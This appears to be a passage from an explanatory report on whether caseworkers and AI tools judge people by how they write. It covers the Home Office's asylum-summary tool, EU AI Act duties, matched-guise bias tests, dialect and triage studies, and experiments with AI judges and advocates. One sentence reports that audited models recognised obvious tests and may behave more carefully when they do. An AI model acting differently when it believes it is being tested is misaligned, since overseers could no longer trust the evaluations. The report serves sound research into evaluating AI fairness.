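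The experiments described here also can't isolate the effect of wording, because none of them gave caseworkers the same facts in both polished and plain language. The versions differed in the client's competence, motivation or need, or in what the client chose to mention, and any of these can legitimately affect a decision.

Observing real offices avoids an artificial setting but makes it harder to separate causes. *The making of immigrant clients*, a Norwegian thesis, describes caseworkers whose feelings about clients helped them pick out "star candidates" who seemed likely to succeed. The same caseworkers excluded people they classed as "language cases" from services, and these clients were passed around the system and ended up stuck on social security benefits. This may be the most serious harm that a poor command of the language can do, worse than a badly told story, because the office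 comes to see language as the client's whole problem and stops looking for others. Some of these clients, though, may really have needed to learn Norwegian before anything else could help.

A field experiment could combine the realism of observation with the control of a survey. *Differentiation or Discrimination?* (Dietrich, Jankowski and colleagues, 2023) reviews several in which researchers sent requests to real public offices and varied the apparent sender. American housing authorities wrote less friendly replies to people with Hispanic names than to those with white or Black names. German welfare offices replied to natives and non-natives equally often but gave non-natives worse answers. Researchers could use the same method to test whether writing skill affects the reply, by sending the same question under the same name in fluent and clumsy versions. They would need to grade the replies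 as well as count them, because the German offices discriminated only in the quality of their answers.

### Why not remove the discretion?

If officials had no choices to make, a client's charm or confidence couldn't influence them, but rigid rules hurt people whose circumstances nobody foresaw. Berg and colleagues mention scandals in Norway, Australia and the Netherlands in which inflexible enforcement of social security rules drove people into hardship, and several countries have since tried to give officials more freedom.

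Dietrich and colleagues give the simpler example of an official who knows that a client has young children at home and so deals with her case first, before the electricity company cuts her off. A form with no question about children would leave this out. The researchers consider such differentiation legitimate, unlike discrimination based on irrelevant traits such as ethnicity. In their experiment, participants chose which of two equally eligible welfare recipients to help first, and mostly based their choices on need and past behaviour. There were only weak signs that they favoured Germans. However, public employees were no more impartial than people in private jobs, so training and professional norms may offer less protection than one would hope.

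Lipsky thought in 1980 that society wasn't prepared to leave such decisions to machines and fixed formats, because teaching, policing and judging need people who can respond to the situation in front of them. That is a good reason to keep some discretion, but it doesn't justify letting each overworked official decide alone whom to put first.

Döring suggests that offices could set priorities openly, for example by putting people who can't argue for themselves at the front of the queue. This would counter the advantage of well-prepared clients. But it could make the work less satisfying for staff who value their independence, and officials would still have to recognise these people. A man who hands in a half-empty form might be careless or unable to read it, and the official may have only a few minutes to find out which.

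## Where do AI tools already read people's accounts, and what rules apply?

Institutions mostly use AI to check or summarise people's accounts or to draft decisions, and in the documented cases a human still makes or approves the final decision. The clearest example is the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims and since April 2026 has given all its asylum caseworkers an AI tool that summarises interviews. No EU or UK law expressly requires anyone to test whether such a tool treats people differently because of how they speak or write.

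### From advice to decisions

| What the tool does with the account | Example | Who decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the teller | Chatbots that draft court filings | A judge |
| Checks or sorts it | A US court's automatic check on new filings | A judge |
| Summarises it | Home Office summaries of asylum interviews | A caseworker |
| Drafts a decision | Nevada's planned tool for unemployment appeals | A human referee |
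| Proposes the outcome | The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | A human arbitrator, who reviews the AI's award |

Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* describes how R. Rex Parris, a California mayor, used ChatGPT to draft his answer to a lawsuit. The chatbot then offered to write his formal requests for evidence and produced them within minutes. Parris had been a trial lawyer for nearly 40 years, so he was unusually well placed to judge the drafts.

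At least one US court already uses AI to check whether filings are sufficient, according to Law360. This can help weak storytellers if the court tells them what is missing. A tenant who learns that her complaint doesn't say when she moved out, for example, can add the date. But if the court simply rejects the complaint, she may lose before a judge has read it.

Nevada agreed in 2024 to pay Google for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, for a human referee to review. Some officials have used AI for drafting without permission. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the UK's borders inspectorate found signs of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office doesn't allow Copilot for either purpose, and managers said they had dealt with these cases. In a July 2025 survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers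 said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. The survey didn't establish what they used them for, but lists of approved tools probably understate how much AI officials use.

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that both sides argue entirely in documents. Because nobody testifies, there would be no oral evidence to offset any bias towards good writing.

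### What the Home Office's tool does

The UK Home Office uses an AI tool to write short summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it has used AI in their case.

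The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) estimates that the department handled about 70,000 cases between April and July 2026, but caseworkers may not have used a summary for every case.

### How a summary can change a case

Suppose an applicant says this in his interview (the example is invented):

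"They took my brother first. I think it was March, before the rains. Then the same man, the one with the burned hand, came to my shop and told me I was next."

The tool might produce this:

"The applicant's brother was abducted in March. The applicant later received a threat at his shop."

Every word of the summary is defensible, but it has weakened his case in several ways:

- It has dropped the man with the burned hand, who connects the abduction to the threat. Without him, the threat could be ordinary extortion.
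- "Told me I was next" has become "received a threat", which could mean almost anything.
- "I think it was March" has become "in March". If the applicant wrote "February" in an earlier statement, the caseworker will see a contradiction where he had only been unsure.
- The detail that makes the story sound like a memory has gone, and asylum officials often treat a lack of detail as a sign of lying.

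Changing the order of an account also matters, though it can help the applicant. If he did not mention his brother until page 40 of the transcript, a summary that lists events in date order would hide the delay, which an official might otherwise have held against him.

Human officials also leave out connecting facts, as in the Finnish summary of Mustafa's interview. But a caseworker who conducted the interview may remember what the notes omit, and an AI tool's tendencies affect every case it handles.

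Johari (2026), a law lecturer, points out that a language model writes coherent prose whether or not its source is coherent. This could help people who tell their stories badly, since a rambling account and an orderly one may end up as equally tidy summaries. But the tool has to pick out the facts that matter, and it seems more likely to miss one that the applicant mentions only once among irrelevant material. It could therefore reduce the effect of style while worsening the effect of missing facts. The Home Office hasn't published a test of either effect.

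A caseworker has to read the transcript to be sure whether this has happened, because a summary with a crucial fact missing reads just as smoothly as a complete one. The pilot's summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that the designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

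Ministers say that caseworkers still read the transcripts. Illingworth doubts this because the Home Office also advertises a saving of 23 minutes per case, measured in time spent reviewing transcripts. In Illingworth's view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read its summary instead of the transcript.

The Home Office's figures imply that the average review took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. People can read a document faster when they already know the outline, but reading quickly this way also makes them more likely to skim past whatever the outline left out.

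### How often are the summaries wrong?

The Home Office tested the tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024, and its specialists have checked a small sample since the full rollout.

| | Pilots, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 22% |
| Failed a second check as well | No second check reported | 15% |

The 15% figure comes from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which reports that 30 of the 56 summaries given a second check failed it. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%, even if the specialists chose the summaries at random.

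The live figures aren't directly comparable with the 9% because the Home Office changed the test. In the pilots, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth reports that specialists now fail a summary only if it is factually inconsistent or not useful for getting an overview of the case. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on this can't make a summary fail. A specialist would presumably call a summary with an enormous gap useless, so the failure rate should reflect some omissions, but it could easily not reflect one like that in the case of the man with the burned hand.

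The pilots tested only the effect of summaries that had passed inspection, because specialists had already removed every one they found faulty. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found about the same proportion satisfactory with the tool as without it. Caseworkers now receive summaries that nobody has screened. The specialists check about 50 a month, or roughly 0.3% of cases if Illingworth's estimate is right.

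Critics also cite the evaluation's finding that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries. This is much weaker evidence than the error rates, because only 26 people answered the survey and only six of them weren't fully confident.

A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but it would still have to omit most of a 50-page transcript from a short summary, and the difficult part is deciding what matters.

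The public may soon learn more about the Home Office's AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the department has promised updated evaluations and that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's topics. But in June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information about how it had evaluated its pilots.

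### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

The Home Office's main defence is that trained caseworkers make every decision. This is a real safeguard, but caseworkers will look for mistakes only if they have time and some reason for doubt.

Caseworkers have little time. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. Staff who quit typically did so after about 11 months. The summaries can't have caused these problems, since few caseworkers had the tool then, but caseworkers now have to spot its errors under these conditions. They also get little chance to learn from mistakes, because a change of computer system had left the Home Office unable to tell its decision-making units how appeals turned out.

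Medicine has better evidence on whether people correct an AI tool or follow it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave medical exam questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered each question alone, read an AI analysis and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

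| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant started with the correct answer and abandoned it | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Participant started with a wrong answer and corrected it | 36.4% | 17.4% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with a correct answer kept it about 90% of the time. Most of those who started with a wrong answer failed to correct it even when the AI was right. If anything, participants were too reluctant to change their answers.

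This is encouraging, but asylum caseworkers are in a worse position to resist. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they had the full question in front of them. A caseworker who starts with the summary has no earlier opinion to defend, and she can't tell from the summary what is missing. The experiment suggests reading the transcript first and using the summary only as a check, but this would give up much of the time that the tool saves.

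Appeals are a slow and expensive way to correct a summary. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24, and the backlog has grown. An applicant who doesn't know a summary exists can't ask his lawyer to check it for mistakes.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them. These include tools that help authorities examine asylum applications, and the Act expressly covers assessing how reliable the evidence is. They also include tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, tools that do similar work in arbitration and other private dispute resolution, and tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

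For these systems, the Act requires risk management, suitable training data, enough transparency for users to interpret the output, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the new date applies to the annex containing this list.

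Even then, summarising tools might be exempt from the duties. The Act exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task, if it poses no significant risk and doesn't materially influence the decision. A developer could argue that summarising is preparatory. That argument seems weak where officials rely on the summary to understand the claim, but regulators and courts will have to settle it.

None of this binds the Home Office, since the UK has left the EU. UK officials still have general duties to follow a fair procedure and consider the relevant evidence. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that the Home Office's use of the tools is likely to be unlawful, partly because applicants can't correct summaries they never see. The opinion isn't a court ruling, and a campaign group commissioned it, but its complaint about fairness is persuasive.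 The Home Office lets applicants correct the record of their interview, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't also be able to correct the summary that the caseworker may read first.

A duty to give reasons is of limited help. If the summary leaves out the man with the burned hand, the caseworker will probably say in the refusal letter that the account of the threat was vague. The applicant will learn that the caseworker wanted more detail, but not that the summary left out detail he had already given.

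Rights to human review don't address this problem either. EU and UK data-protection law generally lets people ask for a human to intervene when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them, but asylum applicants already have a human decision-maker. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended the idea somewhat, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is an open question whether a summary could count too.

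Johari argues that neither EU data-protection law nor the new EU rules on asylum procedure requires authorities to check whether a model's training data represent applicants' languages and cultures. The AI Act's duties on training data come closer because they require developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. A regulator could also read the Act's duty of accuracy as covering tools whose results change when an account is reworded. But a developer could probably satisfy the text of the Act without testing its tool on the same facts written fluently and clumsily.

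In the UK, public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups defined by characteristics such as race and disability. Poor writing isn't one of these characteristics, although it often occurs alongside them. The Home Office says its equality assessments show that it complies with this duty. In the summarisation pilots, it found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test properly for differences among other groups.

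## Do AI decision tools treat the same facts differently when they are written differently?

AI decision tools sometimes treat the same facts differently when the wording changes. In a large test on consumer complaints, the average advantage of any group's writing style was less than one percentage point. But rewording a complaint changed whether the person got money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Studies that gave the AI less evidence have found much larger effects.

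### How to test a tool

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise test in 1960 to study how listeners judge people who speak different languages. It works equally well on software. An office that is thinking of buying a tool to sort complaints or claims could run the test in six steps:

1. Collect real cases, some strong and some weak.
2. Rewrite each case in several styles without changing the facts. Write at least two versions in each style, because any rewording might change the result even if the style stays the same.
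3. Ask someone who doesn't know the tool's decisions to compare each version with the original. Discard any version that changes a date, an amount or how certain a claim is.
4. Give the tool each version separately, and give it some identical texts twice. Many AI tools answer the same text differently on different occasions, so the repeats show how much of the variation has nothing to do with wording.
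5. Compare the decisions in two ways. The group gap is the average difference between styles associated with different social groups. Instability is how often versions of the same case get different results.
6. Change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether a tenant has a signed inventory, and leave the wording alone.

The sixth step is essential because a tool that rejected everybody would pass the first five. The test also needs many cases. If two versions of a case get different results 4% of the time, an office that tests 200 cases in two styles will have a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points on the group gap, so it could easily miss a one-point gap.

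### Thirty-six versions of each complaint

Priest followed most of these steps with consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, but had the facts checked in only a sample of the rewrites. The main results therefore include some versions that may have changed a fact. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two education levels and three socioeconomic levels. Priest explored the data on 2,000 complaints, then registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, which makes it much less likely that the main results are flukes.

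Three systems decided whether each complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary fix such as a corrected record, or money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged its own rewrites and gave a single answer for each. Jev gives a probability for each option, so Priest set a cut-off at which Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model that judged the same texts.

Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles did slightly better, while place made no detectable difference. Among the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in money awards was 0.47 percentage points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83), which favoured the college-educated style when GPT-4o-mini decided. Across all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between GPT-4o-mini's awards to high-status and low-status styles.

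These gaps are small, but they are larger in relative terms because few complaints win money in any style. The 0.84-point gap means that low-status versions were about 8% less likely to get money than high-status ones.

The decisions on individual complaints varied more.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions awarded money | 8.6% | 11.4% | Set to match |
| Two versions of one complaint get different money decisions | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
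| Same figure if awards were random | 15.7% | 20.2% | 15.7–20.2% |
| Complaints on which the 36 versions don't all agree | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |

The third row shows how often results would differ by pure chance. If a tool awards money at random to a share *r* of complaints, two versions of the same complaint get different results with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), because either the first wins and the second loses or the reverse. The GPT models gave different results about a quarter to a third as often as chance would, so the complaint itself mostly determines the decision.

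### What this means for 100,000 complaints

Suppose a regulator used one of these tools on 100,000 complaints. With a group gap of 0.5 percentage points, 500 more people would get money if everyone wrote in the favoured style than if everyone wrote in the other. But for 2,600 to 6,300 people, the result would depend on which of two versions of their complaint they sent.

The number of people whose result depends on wording can be much larger than the group gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. Suppose 3,800 people's results depended on whether the college-educated or the high-school version was used. If 2,150 of them would succeed only with the college version and 1,650 only with the high-school version, the group gap would be 500 people.

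The risk is also concentrated among people whose complaints can win. GPT-4o-mini would award money to about 8,600 of the 100,000 based on the first version of their complaints. About half of the 3,800 changed results would be wins that became losses, so roughly 1,900 of the 8,600 winners, or 22%, would have got nothing with another version. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is 28%. These rates of arbitrary failure are high, but they aren't visible in the overall percentages because most complaints win nothing however they are worded.

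### Is style to blame, or any rewording?

Most of the instability seems to have little to do with sounding educated or poor. Two models each wrote every style independently, so Priest could compare rewrites in the same style with rewrites in different styles. The table shows the average share of Jev's probability that moved from one remedy to another.

| What changed | Probability that moved |
|---|---|
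| Nothing (same text, submitted twice) | 2.1% |
| Order of the answer options | 5.8% |
| Wording, but not the style | 9.1% |
| Wording and style | 9.2% |

Changing the style as well as the wording made almost no extra difference. Priest estimates that style effects common to both rewriting models explain 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money between versions. The design could miss style effects that appear in only one model's rewrites, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

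Even when Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts again a day or two later, it chose a different remedy 2.8% of the time. That figure includes switches between no remedy and a non-monetary one, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8%.

Instability is therefore a different problem from the one that people who write badly usually face. A skilled writer can't easily tell which wording the tool will favour, so instability may harm skilled and unskilled writers about equally. It could still favour people with resources, because someone with access to the same model could try ten drafts and send the one that gets the best result.

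The small gap between groups appears to be a real effect of style. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the college-educated and high-school styles was 0.032 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (money). Priest attributed 0.014 of this to differences in delivery, 0.010 to structure and only 0.002 to content. These are statistical associations, and Jev scored the features, so the exact split is uncertain.

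GPT-4o-mini can apparently treat the styles differently without correctly identifying the writer's age or education. When Priest asked it to label the writers, it labeled 96% of them young and 92% college-educated, although half of the versions imitated older people and half imitated people who had finished only high school. Asking a tool to describe the writer is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

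### How much more do facts matter?

In the control that changed the facts, GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints in ways meant to preserve their style. One kind of edit added a documented bank error that had cost the writer a specific sum. Another made the problem the writer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first kind of edit than after the second.

The figure of 49 to 387 times is the effect of the facts divided by the largest average gap between groups. It does not measure instability. GPT-5-mini had the highest ratio, 387, but was also the least stable of the three systems. It responded less to the facts than GPT-4o-mini did, and its ratio is so high only because its largest group gap was tiny, about 0.003 on the same scale.

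The edits were also about as strong as changes of fact can be. A smaller edit, multiplying every dollar amount by ten, raised the GPT models' money awards by 6 to 12 points. That is still far more than any gap between groups, so forgetting to say how much she lost probably hurts a complainant more than poor spelling does.

### What the complaint test leaves out

AI models wrote all the versions, so the effect of real writing could be larger or smaller than the one Priest measured. A model imitating someone who left school at 18 may produce a stereotype, and it probably keeps the complaint fairly orderly, whereas many people who write badly repeat themselves, jump between events and mention the crucial document once in the middle.

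The test also can't measure the effect of missing facts, because it keeps the facts fixed. If a complainant forgot to mention a letter from the bank, all 36 versions left it out, so a tool could do well on the test and still fail many people who tell their cases badly.

The rewrites didn't always preserve the facts. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, checked every version of 40 complaints. Claude flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the versions and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they agreed on only 1.8%. The flagged changes mostly involved amounts, events, who was responsible and how certain a claim was. Changed facts don't seem to explain the instability, because excluding the flagged versions reduced it only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The two models had caught nearly all of the deliberate edits, but those edits were blatant, so the models could have missed subtler changes.

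GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger model would probably be better at finding the relevant facts in messy prose, but it might not be more stable, since the newer GPT-5-mini was less stable than GPT-4o-mini. Old models also stay in use. For example, the Home Office's asylum tool reportedly runs on GPT-4o.

Nobody knows which decisions were correct, because the study has no independent judgment of what each complainant deserved. The banks also didn't argue their side. The systems were told in their instructions that only about 3% of complaints lead to compensation. Without that figure, they might have awarded money more often, and more results could have depended on wording.

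### Dialect

Some of the most troubling results concern dialect, which Priest didn't test. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 models that are now old, the newest being GPT-4. It used tweets in African American English and standard American English, many in matched pairs, such as one with "they be feelin too real" and one with "they feel too real".

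In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a tweet as the only evidence against its writer, who was on trial for an unspecified crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In another, the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death. They sentenced to death 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

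A tweet about a bad dream isn't evidence of a crime, so a sensible judge would have acquitted everyone. The models could base a verdict only on guesses about the writer. The experiment is therefore good at detecting prejudice but a poor guide to how much that prejudice would matter in a case with real evidence.

People have the same prejudice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites a 1999 study in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the speaker got far fewer appointments when speaking African American or Chicano English.

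Newer models still show dialect bias, at least in how they describe people. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-4o-mini, to rate matched tweets on traits such as intelligence and laziness. The models generally rated African American English worse. The gap grew when both versions were shown together, though not in every version of the Llama model. If this carries over to decisions, a tool that ranks applicants against each other may be less fair than one that scores each separately.

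The evidence extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports moderate to large biases both in how models describe dialect speakers and in the hypothetical decisions they make about them. Larger models within the same family were more biased, so greater capability evidently doesn't remove the problem by itself.

Abdullah and Orji found much smaller effects. They measured how likely ten models were to follow a statement with words like "reliable" or "shady" when judging a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative words more likely, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on average. Those shifts were only modestly larger than the ones caused by changing an irrelevant detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet"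 more likely for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a consistent stereotype. Formal Nigerian English made negative words less likely than standard American English did, so the models don't penalise everything that sounds Nigerian.

Tests that change only a person's name can miss the effects of how a case is written. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and found no reliable demographic difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. But the models nearly always identified the more obvious tests as tests, and they may respond more carefully when they do.

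A model can also be careful about race and still penalise dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that in Hofmann and colleagues' research, models described African Americans positively when race was mentioned explicitly but judged the dialect harshly. Naming the dialect doesn't seem to produce the same caution, since both Kondapally and colleagues and the German study found more bias when the models were told which dialect they were reading. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect labels.

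### Typos and tone in medical triage

Small changes in wording can affect medical advice too. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered AI-generated cancer cases and real health questions from Reddit in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. They checked whether the alterations changed the models' advice about managing at home, seeing a clinician, and getting a test or referral.

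The models sometimes changed their advice when they received the same message again, so the researchers subtracted those changes. The table gives the remaining changes in percentage points.

| What changed in the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | No clear effect |
| Hedging or anxious language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
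| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The result for extra spaces is the hardest to defend, because spacing has no bearing on a patient's health, whereas dramatic language might indicate how bad the pain is. The advice also tended to shift toward less care. With dramatic language, the models wrongly told patients to manage at home 5.9 percentage points more often. However, a small AI model wrote the hedged and dramatic versions and also classified the advice, so its mistakes could account for some of the apparent changes.

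A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared the judgments of five models with those of ten physicians. It used the majority view of three physicians on each original message as the correct answer. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the individual physicians at 90.5%. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the rewriting added emphasis, as in "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

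Judging from the paper's figures, the physicians' accuracy also fell by roughly 5 points on the emphatic versions. Part of that fall comes from the study's design, because the physicians' own votes defined the correct answers for the original messages. The true difference between GPT-4o and the physicians is therefore probably larger than it appears from these two numbers.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same answer to the original and the rewritten message. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across changes of tone and gender, while DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. Because these cases were selected for the physicians' consistency, it would be unfair to use them to compare physicians with the models. But the drops are good evidence that the models were responding to something most physicians considered irrelevant.

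The two triage studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, rewording led to too little care, while in *Sense and Sensitivity* most of the models recommended too much care, often more so after rewording. A patient who writes badly therefore can't predict which kind of mistake a model will make.

### Why do some studies find much larger effects?

Some of the difference comes from measuring different things. The triage figures measure how often advice changed, so the comparable figure from Priest is 2.6% to 6.3%, not the half-point group gap. Hofmann and colleagues measured group gaps, but for outcomes that were much more common than money awards. Their 4.9-point gap in death sentences is almost six times Priest's largest pooled gap of 0.84 points. In relative terms, the difference is only a little more than twofold, since death sentences were 21% more common for the disfavoured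 dialect and money awards were 9% more common for the favoured style.

The effect of style probably depends most on how much other evidence the model has. A complaint about a bank charge describes what happened, while an unrelated tweet contains no information about the crime, so the model has little to judge except the prose. This suggests that style could matter more in asylum claims, where documents are scarce, than in bank complaints. But none of these studies varied both style and the amount of evidence in the same experiment, so this remains an inference.

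Judging wording is also more reasonable in some tasks than in others. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28, while answers with the same content hedged with phrases like "I think" averaged 2.61, about 20% less. (The paper's headline figure of 25.6% seems to be how much higher the confident answers scored relative to the hedged ones.) An employer may want confidence to count in an interview, but a complaints office has no similar reason to reward it.

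Hedging may also have made the answers seem less detailed than they were. In a sample of the models' explanations, 60 of 66 hedged interviews were faulted for lacking detail, compared with 53 of 66 confident ones. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, an AI tool that assesses asylum claims might classify an honest, hesitant account as vague even when it contains as much detail as a confident one.

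Finally, results vary widely between models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the average loss on the filtered cases ranged from 1.3 to 14.2 points. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which even the direction of bias differed between versions of a model. An office therefore can't safely rely on a result published for a different model, and it needs to repeat the test whenever its supplier updates the tool.

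## Can a better advocate win over an AI judge?

A better advocate can win over an AI judge, at least on questions where the law doesn't clearly favour either side. In the main experiment on this, the strongest of four AI advocates beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging. AI judges may be harder to sway with sympathy than human judges are, but the evidence comes mostly from one case.

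In the tests on consumer complaints, the bank never answered. A litigant in most courts faces an opponent who does, so she can argue fairly well and still lose because the opponent argues better.

### Four AI advocates and 15 hard cases

Suttle and Lillis wanted legal questions on which competent people disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. An AI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two paragraphs on the real parties' arguments.

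GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. The researchers asked each model for the strongest honest argument it could make for a given party in no more than 300 words. Each model wrote ten arguments for each party in each case, five of them after reading the real lawyers' arguments, for a total of 1,200 across all models and cases.

The judges were 20 set-ups, mostly the same models at different reasoning settings. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then named a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates, who were randomly assigned to the parties. No advocate could do well just by getting the better cases, so if a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate should have won about half its trials.

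Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from that even split. For any two advocates, they define pairwise persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The score runs from 0, when the two do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate, which in this example is 75%.

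Even a judge that tossed a coin would rarely score exactly 0, because 100 tosses seldom split evenly. It would average about 0.04.

### How often did the better advocate win?

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Their scores, averaged over all six pairings of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The gap was usually widest between GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, and GPT-4o, the weakest. The table shows five of the judges.

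| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when the parties' order was reversed | Judge gave up its own view after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The cases themselves still mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, clearly favoured one party in 12 or 13 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates were arguing.

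These figures may understate what advocacy can do in a real dispute. All four advocates write fluent, organised prose, and the worst of them is surely better than most people who represent themselves. The judges also received a neutral statement of the facts, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an advocate forgetting one. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately chose questions that had divided appeal judges. Most disputes over a deposit have a clearer answer, and a competent judge should find it more often, whoever is arguing.

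### Firm judgment or guesswork?

A low persuadability score can be a very good sign or a very bad one. Strong and weak advocates will win about equally often before a judge who has worked out her own view of the law, because she will stick to it whoever argues against it. The same is true of a judge who can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

To separate these possibilities, Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide the cases without arguments. They then gave it each case again with one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the party it had ruled against. A judge with a firm view should mostly keep its ruling, while one that is easily led should mostly switch.

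Gemini 3.1 Pro switched only 7% of the time, so its predecessor's low score probably reflects firm judgment. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score of the 20 judges, but it switched 82% of the time. It evidently responds to arguments but can't reliably identify the better of two. An agency that chose its AI judge by the persuadability score alone might pick this one, which would be a serious mistake.

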